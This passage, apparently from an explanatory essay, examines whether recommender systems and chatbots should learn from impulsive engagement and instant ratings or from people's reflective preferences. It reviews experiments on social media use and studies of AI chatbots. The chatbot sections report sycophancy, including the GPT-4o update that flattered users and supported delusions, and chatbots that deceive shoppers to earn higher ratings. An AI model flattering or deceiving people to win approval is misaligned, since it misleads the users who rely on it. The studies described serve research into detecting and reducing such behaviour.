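A second random draw decided who would receive a bonus of \$2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted. The bonus group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after it ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, so using the apps less had weakened the habit.

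Allcott and colleagues combined the two results to estimate how much use people would avoid if they had no self-control problems:

1. The bonus works like a price of \$2.50 an hour, and it reduced use by 56 minutes a day. At that rate, it would take a price of about \$2.68 an hour to reduce use by a full hour.
2. In their first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. A price of 2.68 × 24.3/60, or \$1.09 an hour, would have done the same. Temptation therefore makes an hour on these apps seem \$1.09 more valuable at the time than it did in advance.
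3. An extra minute a day over three weeks adds about a third of a minute a day to use in the next three, through habit. Once this has built up fully, it roughly doubles the effect of temptation, from 24 minutes a day to 48.

Those 48 minutes are 31 per cent of average use. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (June 2026), puts the share at about one-third.

The 16 per cent figure is more reliable than the 31 per cent because the experiment measured it directly. The larger figure depends on the model of habit, which fits one result badly. If limits weaken the habit, their effect should grow over the 12 weeks, but Allcott and colleagues point out that it shrank slightly. They also assumed that the limits removed temptation entirely. If some temptation remained, the full effect of temptation would be larger than they estimated. The participants were also volunteers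 in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys encouraged them to choose limits that matched the screen time they considered ideal. Offering the same tool without that encouragement would probably have less effect.

In Carrera and colleagues' gym experiment, many people accepted commitment contracts that made no sense for them, which is a reason to be suspicious of any demand for commitment. The demand for phone limits is more convincing because people chose them repeatedly over 12 weeks instead of once, and those who used them most also tended to report more problems with their phones. On average, participants would give up \$4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

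People were only slightly naive about their future use. Those who received neither treatment underestimated it by about 6 minutes a day, even after a reminder of their recent average. They were more like Fay than like someone who expects to leave after ten items every time, which suggests that some heavy users might quit if a feed became bad enough.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

People who set time limits on an app show that they want less of it, but not which posts they would rather not have seen. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked users about individual tweets. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying and lingering for at least two minutes. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first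 ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. These political tweets were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and they made readers angrier too. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site than the chronological feed did. A company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that its users preferred all of the algorithm's choices, including the political tweets.

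The differences in ratings are small, and overall they slightly favour the algorithm. This is about what one would expect if the available content includes both posts that people value and posts that they consume more than they want to, such as angry political ones.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets the person had rated highest out of roughly twenty. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but mostly because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents and reduced hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So a feed based on what people say they want is not necessarily more open-minded. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not narrow in this way.

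The algorithm had already selected, for engagement, about half of the tweets the researchers could choose from. If they could have chosen from all of Twitter's tweets, they might have found civil ones from the other side that people were happy to see.

### Choosing in a hurry

Behaviour varies in how impulsive it is, so the harm from trusting it should depend on which behaviour a system learns from. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* with a different kind of unwanted choice, unintentionally favouring people of one's own race or gender.

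In their first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list. Each film appeared with the name of a person recommending it, and the researchers assigned the names at random to suggest different races and genders. They told half the participants that they had only five minutes and showed them a clock counting milliseconds. They told the others that they had 15 minutes, which was plenty. People told they had 15 minutes were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group. Among those told they had five minutes, the difference was 3.1 points.

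The researchers then trained one recommendation algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first ranked films recommended by people from the user's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, and the second ranked them about one place higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, supports the theory less clearly. The algorithm trained on rushed choices was again more biased, by 3.3 places compared with 1.9 for the one trained on unrushed choices. But the men's own choices showed no statistically significant bias in either condition, and their estimated bias was slightly smaller when they were rushed. It is hard to attribute the difference between the algorithms to rushing if rushing didn't visibly change the men's choices.

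Agan and colleagues also compared two parts of Facebook. People scroll through the News Feed quickly, but they think harder about whom to add from People You May Know, a list of suggested friends. For 662 American users, the News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race higher than the user's stated interest in them could explain. Posts from the user's own group that the user had little wish to see ranked nearly as high as more welcome posts from other groups. The researchers found no such bias in the friend suggestions, and they found the same pattern in India with Hindus and Muslims. Facebook's two algorithms differ in many other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best, but it fits the first film experiment.

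On Facebook, then, a ranking by stated preferences would have shown people more posts from outside their racial or religious group, while on Twitter it showed them fewer from outside their political group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately, not just on impulse. So a designer can't assume that slower choices will always be more generous to other groups.

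The same problem arises outside social media. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an algorithm that automates a radiologist's work. It learns to predict the diagnoses she makes in the moment, but the hospital would rather have her reflective judgement.

### Asking a few people to interpret the clicks of many

The most direct remedy is for the company to ask users how much they wanted to see. If Fay says that she wanted to see 10 items and the company's records show 14, she saw 4 on impulse. Setting $p/(1-p)$ equal to 4 gives a $p$ of 0.8, which the company couldn't have worked out from session length alone. The company still shouldn't aim to minimize unwanted use, because it could do that by driving her away.

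Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using satisfaction surveys to check whether people are happier after longer sessions, but this check can't show whether one feed is better for them than another. With the more moreish of Fay's feeds, their formula gives an average value of about −0.3 for a ten-item session and 4.4 for a thirty-item one. Longer sessions are better on this feed because the very long ones mostly happen on days when her interest lasts. Yet her average satisfaction is 1 with this feed and 4.75 with the original, and the company has to compare those averages to find out that the moreish feed is much worse for her.

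Companies can't ask users about every post, so surveys produce far less data than clicks do. In 2021, Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt proposed using survey answers to decide how much weight to give passive engagement. Their method counts it only as far as it agrees with, and helps to predict, what users say they want. Suppose that for 50 per cent of posts in general, users say they want more like them. If the figure is 80 per cent for posts they share but still 50 per cent for posts they linger on, then sharing is good evidence that they want something and lingering is no evidence. A company could apply these weights to millions of posts that no survey covers, though any errors in the survey answers would carry over.

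Some behaviour is also informative without a survey. If many people leave as soon as a reminder to take a break appears, they were probably staying on impulse. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the feed is probably becoming more moreish. And if autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

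### Do people come back?

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose learning from return visits instead of clicks. Their idea is that a useful visit makes someone more likely to return for a long time, while the pull of a merely moreish one soon fades. They write the rate at which a person opens the app at time $t$ as

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left( a_1 b_1 e^{-b_1 (t-t')} + a_2 b_2 e^{-b_2 (t-t')} \right)$$

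Here $\mu$ is a background rate, and the sum runs over her earlier visits. For each visit, $a_1$ measures how moreish the content was, and $a_2$ measures how useful it was. The numbers $b_1$ and $b_2$ set how fast the two effects fade, and the method assumes that $b_1$ is larger.

In most of their simulations, $b_1$ is 4 and $b_2$ is 1. If a visit was equally moreish and useful, the impulse to return is at first four times as strong as the considered wish to return. After one unit of time, the considered wish is five times as strong as the impulse. A learner can therefore separate the two by looking at when people come back. Agarwal and colleagues prove that unlimited data would determine both, provided that the two effects fade at different rates, that the person sees varied enough content, and that what she sees doesn't depend on when she visited before.

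The only tests so far used simulated users who behave exactly as the model assumes. For these users, the method found the most useful content, while ranking by a mixture of usefulness and moreishness lost almost half the value when the two conflicted even slightly. The method also needed a lot of data. One test used about a million visits by a single user, which would take 56 years at 50 visits a day. Pooling data from similar users would reduce the amount needed from each.

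A bigger problem is the assumption that impulses fade first. The mathematics can separate a fast effect from a slow one, but identifying the slow one as what the user values depends entirely on this assumption. Agarwal and colleagues exclude long-term addiction, in which a person may keep returning however good or bad her visits were. Yet Allcott and colleagues found that reducing use for three weeks still lowered it up to six weeks later. If impulsive scrolling builds a habit that lasts this long, the method will count some of the habit as usefulness and recommend more of what created it.

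### Perhaps people enjoy it

A simpler explanation for all this scrolling is that people like it. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that when several billion people spend hours a day on social media, the natural conclusion is that they get a lot out of it. Even by their higher estimate, self-control problems account for less than a third of use. Habitual use isn't necessarily a bad sign either, since someone who has learned which accounts are funny, or made friends on a site, has good reason to use it more than she did at first.

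Surveys may miss some of this enjoyment. A person asked whether she wants more celebrity gossip may say no because that seems the respectable answer. Agan and colleagues concede that people sometimes state preferences just to placate a surveyor. They have some evidence that this didn't happen in their own study, since none of the 50 participants they asked had guessed that it was about race. But that evidence doesn't apply to questions about gossip, because people know which answer sounds respectable.

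The enjoyment would also change the calculation in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where the items that Fay sees on impulse have a value of zero. If she enjoyed each of those four items as much as whatever else she would have been doing, she would lose nothing by seeing them, and the more moreish feed would be worth 5 to her instead of 1.

The phone experiment partly answers this objection, because its participants did more than complain in a survey. They accepted limits that stopped them from using their apps, and many would have paid to keep the limits. It is much less clear that cutting back made them happier. The limits raised an overall measure of well-being by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The bonus raised it by 0.09, mainly through better concentration, with no clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

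The case that people want to use these apps less is therefore stronger than the case that doing so would make them much happier. That is a reason to let them decide. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider measures to help users act on their long-run preferences. If users set their own time limits, a company doesn't have to work out which clicks reflect their judgement. About a fifth of the people offered limits in the experiment did not keep any that constrained them, and they could go on scrolling as before.

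## A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings

Grace skips her sister's birthday dinner after a quarrel, then asks a chatbot whether she did the right thing. The chatbot might reply that she probably owes her sister an apology, or that she was right to put herself first. Grace can rate the reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the developer may use her rating to train the next version.

Grace rates a reply seconds after reading it, when flattery feels good and she hasn't yet spoken to her sister. This may limit how well her rating reflects what she wants. It still seems like better evidence than the scrolling that social media companies learn from, because she is giving an opinion.

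### From ratings to replies

Training pushes a chatbot towards replies that score highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score for ChatGPT's replies combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

Grace's momentary preference enters through the question of what users like. A reward model fitted to thumbs-up ratings predicts how likely people are to approve of a reply. Suppose that 60 per cent of people in her position would approve of the candid reply and 80 per cent of the flattering one. On the logarithmic scale used for the cake, these replies score ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Suppose also that a second signal, based on the views of careful reviewers, gives the candid reply 2 and the flattering one 1. The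 total then depends on the weight that the developer puts on user ratings:

| Weight on user ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 1.69 |
| 1.5 | 2.61 | 3.08 |

The flattering reply wins at any weight above about 1.02. A developer might raise the weight past that point for a good reason, such as that a thumbs-down usually points to a real fault, without realising that this makes the chatbot flatter people.

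Training can also turn a mild preference into a fixed habit. Suppose half of the chatbot's drafts flatter Grace, the drafts are otherwise alike, and the chatbot sends the highest-scoring of five. At a weight of 1.5 it will flatter her 97 per cent of the time, although most people would have approved of the candid reply too. Researchers call choosing the highest-scoring draft *best-of-N sampling* and use it to find out what a reward model encourages.

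### Four reasons for the same click

If Grace gives the flattering reply a thumbs-up, she could have any of these reasons:

| Reason | What she thinks as she clicks | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Akrasia | The candid reply was better, and she owes an apology | She says so if someone asks her at that moment |
| Deception | The flattering reply is correct | She changes her mind when she learns how her sister saw the evening |
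| No settled view | She hasn't decided whether she wants comfort or advice | Her answer varies with the day or the wording of the question |
| A considered wish | She wants comfort | She still wants it after thinking it over |

She is acting against her own judgement only in the first of these cases. Deception here doesn't have to be intended, since a chatbot can leave her with a false belief just by agreeing with her. If she wants comfort on reflection, her rating is a good guide to her ideal preference and the developer should follow it.

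### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with people and flattered them too much. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised virtually any idea uncritically and even supported delusions. According to OpenAI, the model also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

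In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, on 2 May, explains what changed in training. The update combined several changes, including some involving memory and more recent data, and each had looked like an improvement on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse. That is much like moving from the second row of the table of weights to the third, though OpenAI gives no weights and calls its explanation an early assessment.

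OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it relied on for release decisions measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

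The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem, because part of the training had rewarded the model for replies that people liked at first sight, and the test measured, among other things, that same first reaction. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

So a chatbot can do well on momentary approval and still cause an outcry within days. This doesn't mean anyone gave a rating against their own judgement. The people who clicked thumbs-up may not have been the people who complained. Some users may have believed the praise, and others may have enjoyed it at first and then grown tired of it.

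### What people approve of in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of ordinary use of Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, which employs two of the study's four authors. It calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A conversation has *disempowerment potential* if it could push her in one of these directions. If Claude told Grace that her sister was plotting against her, that could distort her beliefs. If Grace let Claude decide whether her sister was a bad person, that could distort her value judgements. And if she asked Claude for a message cutting off contact and sent it word for word, that could distort her actions.

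The researchers used one Claude model to filter out conversations where none of this was relevant, such as purely technical ones, and another to rate the rest from "none" to "severe". They applied this to 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. To see what people approved of, they also classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated over the previous year or so. The table combines their results with the rates in Anthropic's summary of the study:

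| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential, December 2025 | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate where distortion had apparently happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

Severe cases are rare, but the risk is much higher in conversations like Grace's. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

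The drop in ratings in the last column seems to show people changing their minds after acting on what the chatbot gave them, but it is partly a result of how the classifier worked. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude did tell it afterwards "it wasn't me", or that they should have listened to their own intuition. For actions and value judgements, the classifier's signs that distortion had happened often included regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. For beliefs, the signs were that a person had adopted a false belief or acted on it, so the classifier picked out people who were mostly still convinced. Nobody compared the same person's ratings before and after acting.

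The cases of false belief are clear examples of deception. These people rated the conversation highly because they thought Claude had helped them see the truth, and their approval could last as long as the belief. The cases of regret are harder to classify. A person who says she should have listened to her intuition may have overridden a doubt at the time, which is close to akrasia. She may instead have found the chatbot's script convincing until it went wrong, or she may be judging with hindsight a message that seemed reasonable when she sent it.

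Sharma and colleagues point out several limits. A rating covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the person liked, and there is no record of how she would have rated a different one. People who rate conversations may not be typical users. The researchers studied only Claude, looked at each conversation in isolation and relied on imperfect automatic classifiers. The topic doesn't seem to explain the high ratings, since the same pattern appeared in every domain.

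They also suggest that people may have a robust desire to defer. They don't treat deference as a fault in itself, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to hand over authority. If Grace has thought about it and wants a chatbot to word her difficult messages, her thumbs-up reflects a considered wish, and a chatbot that kept asking about her values would be a nuisance. Anthropic's summary supports part of this reading, since it describes people actively asking "what should I do?" and Claude obliging, with little sign that Claude was pushing them.

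Some people regretted deferring to the chatbot once they saw the results. Signs that actions had been distorted appeared in about 1 conversation in 5,600, but the true figure is probably higher, because a person who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. We can't tell from the data how many of the others would endorse their deference if they thought about it.

Users' taste for deference does not automatically carry over to the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies and collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used best-of-N sampling to see which replies were preferred by a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Letting the reward model choose from more replies did not make its choices much more or less likely to be disempowering. The reward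 model therefore lacked the strong preference for disempowering replies that raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it did not discourage them either. The program that classified the replies was noisy, so the true effect could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

### Experiments with flattery

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on how flattery affects people. Records of real conversations can't show this, because people who receive flattery may differ from those who don't. The researchers first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum readers had ruled against the writer in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them on average.

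The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some got a version that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the rest got one that did not. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In another experiment, 804 people read about invented conflicts, and the effects on their judgement were larger. Cheng and colleagues published a version of the study with a third experiment in *Science* in 2026, which brought the total to 2,405 participants.

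These users' opinion of their own behaviour rose along with their opinion of the chatbot, which looks more like deception than akrasia. Akratic users would have enjoyed the flattery while still thinking that they owed an apology. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so users may not have thought about it.

It is less clear whether the flattery left them worse off. Forum readers had judged the person to be wrong in the invented conflicts, but nobody knew who was at fault in the real ones, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured people's willingness to make amends but did not check what they later did. Still, the flattering chatbot endorsed people whether or not they deserved it, so it must have misled at least some of them.

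Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer study, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Over three weeks, 1,364 participants either had 12 conversations each about personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or had no chatbot. At the end, people with the flattering version felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version), although they spent just as much time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from a secondary measure, and the researchers had chosen topics where uncritical support was likely to do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

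In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. The flattering version was the choice of 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that theirs was the most objective.

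Deception about the advice is therefore a poor explanation for this choice, because the people who chose flattery knew they liked it for reasons other than better advice. That makes akrasia possible, but the researchers didn't ask whether anyone thought they ought to have chosen another version. Feeling understood is a good reason to continue a conversation, so many of the choices may have been considered. They also hadn't been told that three weeks of flattery might make their friends seem less satisfying, so they may have chosen it without knowing about this effect.

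OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode partly by promising users a choice of personalities. When participants in a study by Ibrahim and colleagues had such a choice, most picked the flattering personality, which is a reason to doubt that offering one will reduce flattery much.

### What people say they want from a chatbot

Developers could also ask people directly what matters to them in an answer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used a public data set in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. The participants first rated the importance of seven qualities, such as being factual, safe or creative. Each then held about six conversations and scored every answer from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each opening prompt.

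Length had the strongest influence on the scores, though the survey hadn't asked about it. If two answers to the same prompt differed in length by one standard deviation, the longer one scored 5.6 points higher on average, after allowing for other features and for which model wrote each answer. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, and refusals or disclaimers lowered scores by 2.1.

Participants gave safety an average importance of 80 out of 100, yet cautious phrases had almost no effect on the scores they gave answers. In general, people who said a quality was important gave little or no extra credit to answers that scored higher on a simple text measure of it. At first, these results seem to suggest that people don't know what they want, or don't reward what they say they value.

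But the text measures may be flawed. People didn't perceive answers with more cautious phrases as any safer, so someone who cared about safety had no reason to reward them. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how other participants perceived each model. People who cared more about a quality did give higher scores to models that others saw as strong in it. Length may also have affected scores partly through perception, since people perceived longer answers as more factual. If a long answer only seems more factual, a reader who rewards it is mistaken about the answer, not about her own priorities.

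People's specific requests were a better guide to how much credit they gave length than their general priorities were. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less credit in later ones. For most features, the credit a person gave varied at least as much between her own conversations as it did between people. A person may have no settled view of how long an answer should be, or she may have a sensible one that depends on the question.

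Nobody asked participants whether they endorsed their own ratings, so none of this is evidence of akrasia. The study does show how easily a researcher could mistake a poor measurement for an inner conflict. It covers only short sessions with models from late 2023. With so few conversations per person, personal information improved predictions of which answer someone would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11 points.

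### What developers say they aim for

Developers have written down aims that don't depend on ratings. *Claude's Constitution*, a January 2026 document from Anthropic, describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. It plays a large part in Claude's training and is the final authority on those aims. OpenAI's similar document, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages sycophancy. These documents supply normative assumptions, since under a rule against flattery, flattery counts as a mistake even if every user rewards it.

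Writing down an aim doesn't ensure that a model meets it. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite having the Model Spec, and concluded that stated goals need strong tests to support them. Anthropic warns that Claude might not always live up to its constitution. According to Anthropic figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. For conversations about relationships, such as Grace's, the figure was 25 per cent.

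Both companies also say they want to look beyond single replies. After the update, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay its release. It had been researching emotional reliance, but did not yet check for it before a release. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mostly examine individual exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time. It suggests studying how each user's conversations develop, and adds that reducing sycophancy won't be enough, because users often take an active part in giving up their own judgement.

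Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that the whole approach is short-sighted. They use "alignment myopia" to mean training on immediate preferences while paying too little attention to later consequences. They review evidence that benefits people notice at once can come with harms that appear slowly. In one year-long study they cite, cancer specialists became more productive with AI at first, but their expertise gradually eroded. Ratings given after each answer would have reflected the increased productivity without detecting the loss of expertise.

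Measuring results over a longer period doesn't solve the problem by itself. Denton and colleagues point to recommender systems that count return visits, which can reward habits that are bad for people. Waiting to ask people whether they are satisfied helps with mistakes they eventually notice, but the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs were still satisfied, and they might give the same answer a year later.

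Denton and colleagues also accept that training a model for people's long-term good raises the question of who decides what that is. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose leaving much of the decision to the user. Developers would offer an optional mode aimed at long-term well-being. In this mode, the user could ask the chatbot to be a "concierge" that does what she says, a "collaborator" that thinks with her or a "coach" that challenges her. The coach would have to justify its objections, and she could always overrule it.

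If Grace chose the coach on a calm morning, the developer could learn something from her choice that it couldn't learn from her thumbs-up. But she could still switch to the concierge as soon as the coach told her to apologise. Removing that option would make the coach mode a commitment device, which she might not want. The developer would also need a way to score the coach's advice. If Grace and her sister make up two months and forty conversations later, it will be hard to tell which replies helped, if any.

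## Ratings given later or after reflection

Grace rated the chatbot's reply before she had spoken to her sister. A developer could try to model how flattery distorts such ratings. Or it could collect better ones by asking her again once she knows how things turned out, or by helping her think before she answers. The second approach seems to avoid the need for a choice model that identifies which of her ratings are mistakes.

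### Rating advice after seeing the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. People who rate advice straight away have to guess how well it will work, and the advice itself influences their guess. Training a chatbot to get high ratings therefore rewards it for making people too optimistic. Letting people live through the real consequences before they rate the advice could harm them, so the method simulates the consequences.

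In their main example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a shop's chatbot knows the details of the three televisions on sale. Training has four steps:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A language model works out the result, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution.
3. The customer sees this result and only then judges the service, by comparing it with another shop's.
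4. Training makes the chatbot behave more as it did in the conversations that customers preferred.

Ordinary training from ratings leaves out the second step. With that step, the chatbot gains nothing by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution, because the customer finds out before judging. The simulation can contain errors, as long as the chatbot's claims don't influence those errors.

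Liang and colleagues score a customer's outcome as −1 if the item bought lacks the required feature and 0 if the customer buys nothing. If the item has the feature, the score is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so the best score is 1. In one set of simulations, training on immediate ratings raised customers' average rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average outcome score was −0.71. Training on ratings given with hindsight led to a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher average outcome score, 0.18.

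The researchers then had 200 real people shop with one of the two chatbots. The participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the item, and a return counted as regret.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
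| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A shop that looked only at the first row would see almost no difference between the two chatbots.

A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings can still deceive customers, because they learn only about what they bought. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot said that only a \$950 model had them, although a \$770 one did too. She bought the \$950 model, which scored 770/950, or 0.81, and she could not find out that she had overpaid.

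Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight ratings approach those of a person who has seen everything that follows. If she sees $N$ steps of the consequences, the error in how she compares two outcomes is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50.

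This proof assumes that the rater has fixed preferences and makes only random errors, so it covers ignorance but not akrasia. The cake-eater already knows how she will feel tomorrow, so she would learn nothing new from a simulation of it and might still choose the cake. The shopping study could not test for akrasia either, because the researchers told participants which feature they needed, leaving little room for inner conflict.

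A real delay might help with temptation for a different reason: the cake is gone by morning. But the pleasure is also over by then, while any stomach ache is still being felt. A person who gives too much weight to the present could therefore judge the cake too harshly in the morning, just as she was too keen on it the evening before.

### Asking again two days later

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to reconsider their own chatbot conversations. They built a browser extension that asks for a rating after a conversation on any of nine topics, such as travel or relationships. If the person later opens an email, such as a booking confirmation, that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, the extension shows her the conversation again and asks for a new rating.

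Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, mostly about homework, and collected both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart. People changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 cases, and lowered it in 32 of those. They changed their rating of the answer's relevance more often, in 54 cases, but a third of those changes were upward.

The overall change was statistically significant for only one of the five qualities, trust (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence, because five independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 23 per cent of the time even if nothing had changed.

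Some participants explained why their ratings had changed. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another raised their ratings of an answer about a school project after reading several papers on the subject. Both had learned something, so their later ratings were better informed. Neither case suggests that the person had first rated an answer against their own judgement.

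Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't treat either rating as correct, because they can't tell whether a person's judgement improved, her expectations changed, or she simply found the outcome obvious once she knew it. One participant said the surveys made her notice how often the chatbot affirmed her, and she became more critical of it. Her more critical view may well be an improvement, but it means her later ratings partly reflect the study itself. The extension only collects ratings, so training a chatbot on them remains a proposal.

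### Helping people think before they answer

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried to produce reflection within a single session. Their 21 participants watched a simulated agent gather apples and rubbish in four orchards, each with a different owner. The participants had to teach a system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour.

A participant first judged a few varied examples and explained her judgements. A language model then guessed which features she was relying on and suggested others she might consider. If this changed her mind, she could go through the examples again, as 7 of the 21 participants did. She also judged the example the model was least certain about. The model then used the whole conversation to judge new cases on her behalf.

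Each participant labelled 50 cases to test the model. Its accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for a version without the reflective conversation. In a second study, with nine people and dilemmas about self-driving cars, the figures were 65 and 53 per cent, but a simple neural network trained on 30 of each person's own labels did better than either, at 79 per cent.

These results show that a reflective conversation helps to predict what people say afterwards, but not that those later answers are closer to what they value. Participants labelled the test cases after the conversation, and several told interviewers that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. The model given the conversation may have done better partly because the conversation had changed the answers. Blair and colleagues did not check whether people gave the same answers a week later.

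People may also give the answer that sounds good, even if they wouldn't want anyone to act on it, as can happen in surveys about celebrity gossip.

### Showing an AI what you want

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) found that people's choices conveyed their preferences to an AI agent better than their written instructions did. If reflection produces better evidence, people should be able to convey their preferences well in writing. The study's 267 American participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their own choices while writing. One agent received only a person's choices and another only her instructions, and both ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers then compared the agents' decisions with the person's own choices in 13 new pairs. Any of these decisions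 could determine her bonus, so she had a good reason to write clear instructions.

The agent given people's past choices matched 74 per cent of their new choices, compared with 71 per cent for the agent given written instructions and 65 per cent for an agent given no information about the person. As few as two past choices were as useful as the written instructions, provided the choices weren't easy ones.

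The main problem seems to be that people find such instructions hard to write. When Claude wrote the instructions based on a person's choices, an agent that read them matched 73 per cent of that person's new choices. Claude's instructions were also longer, averaging 1,546 characters against 239 for people's own.

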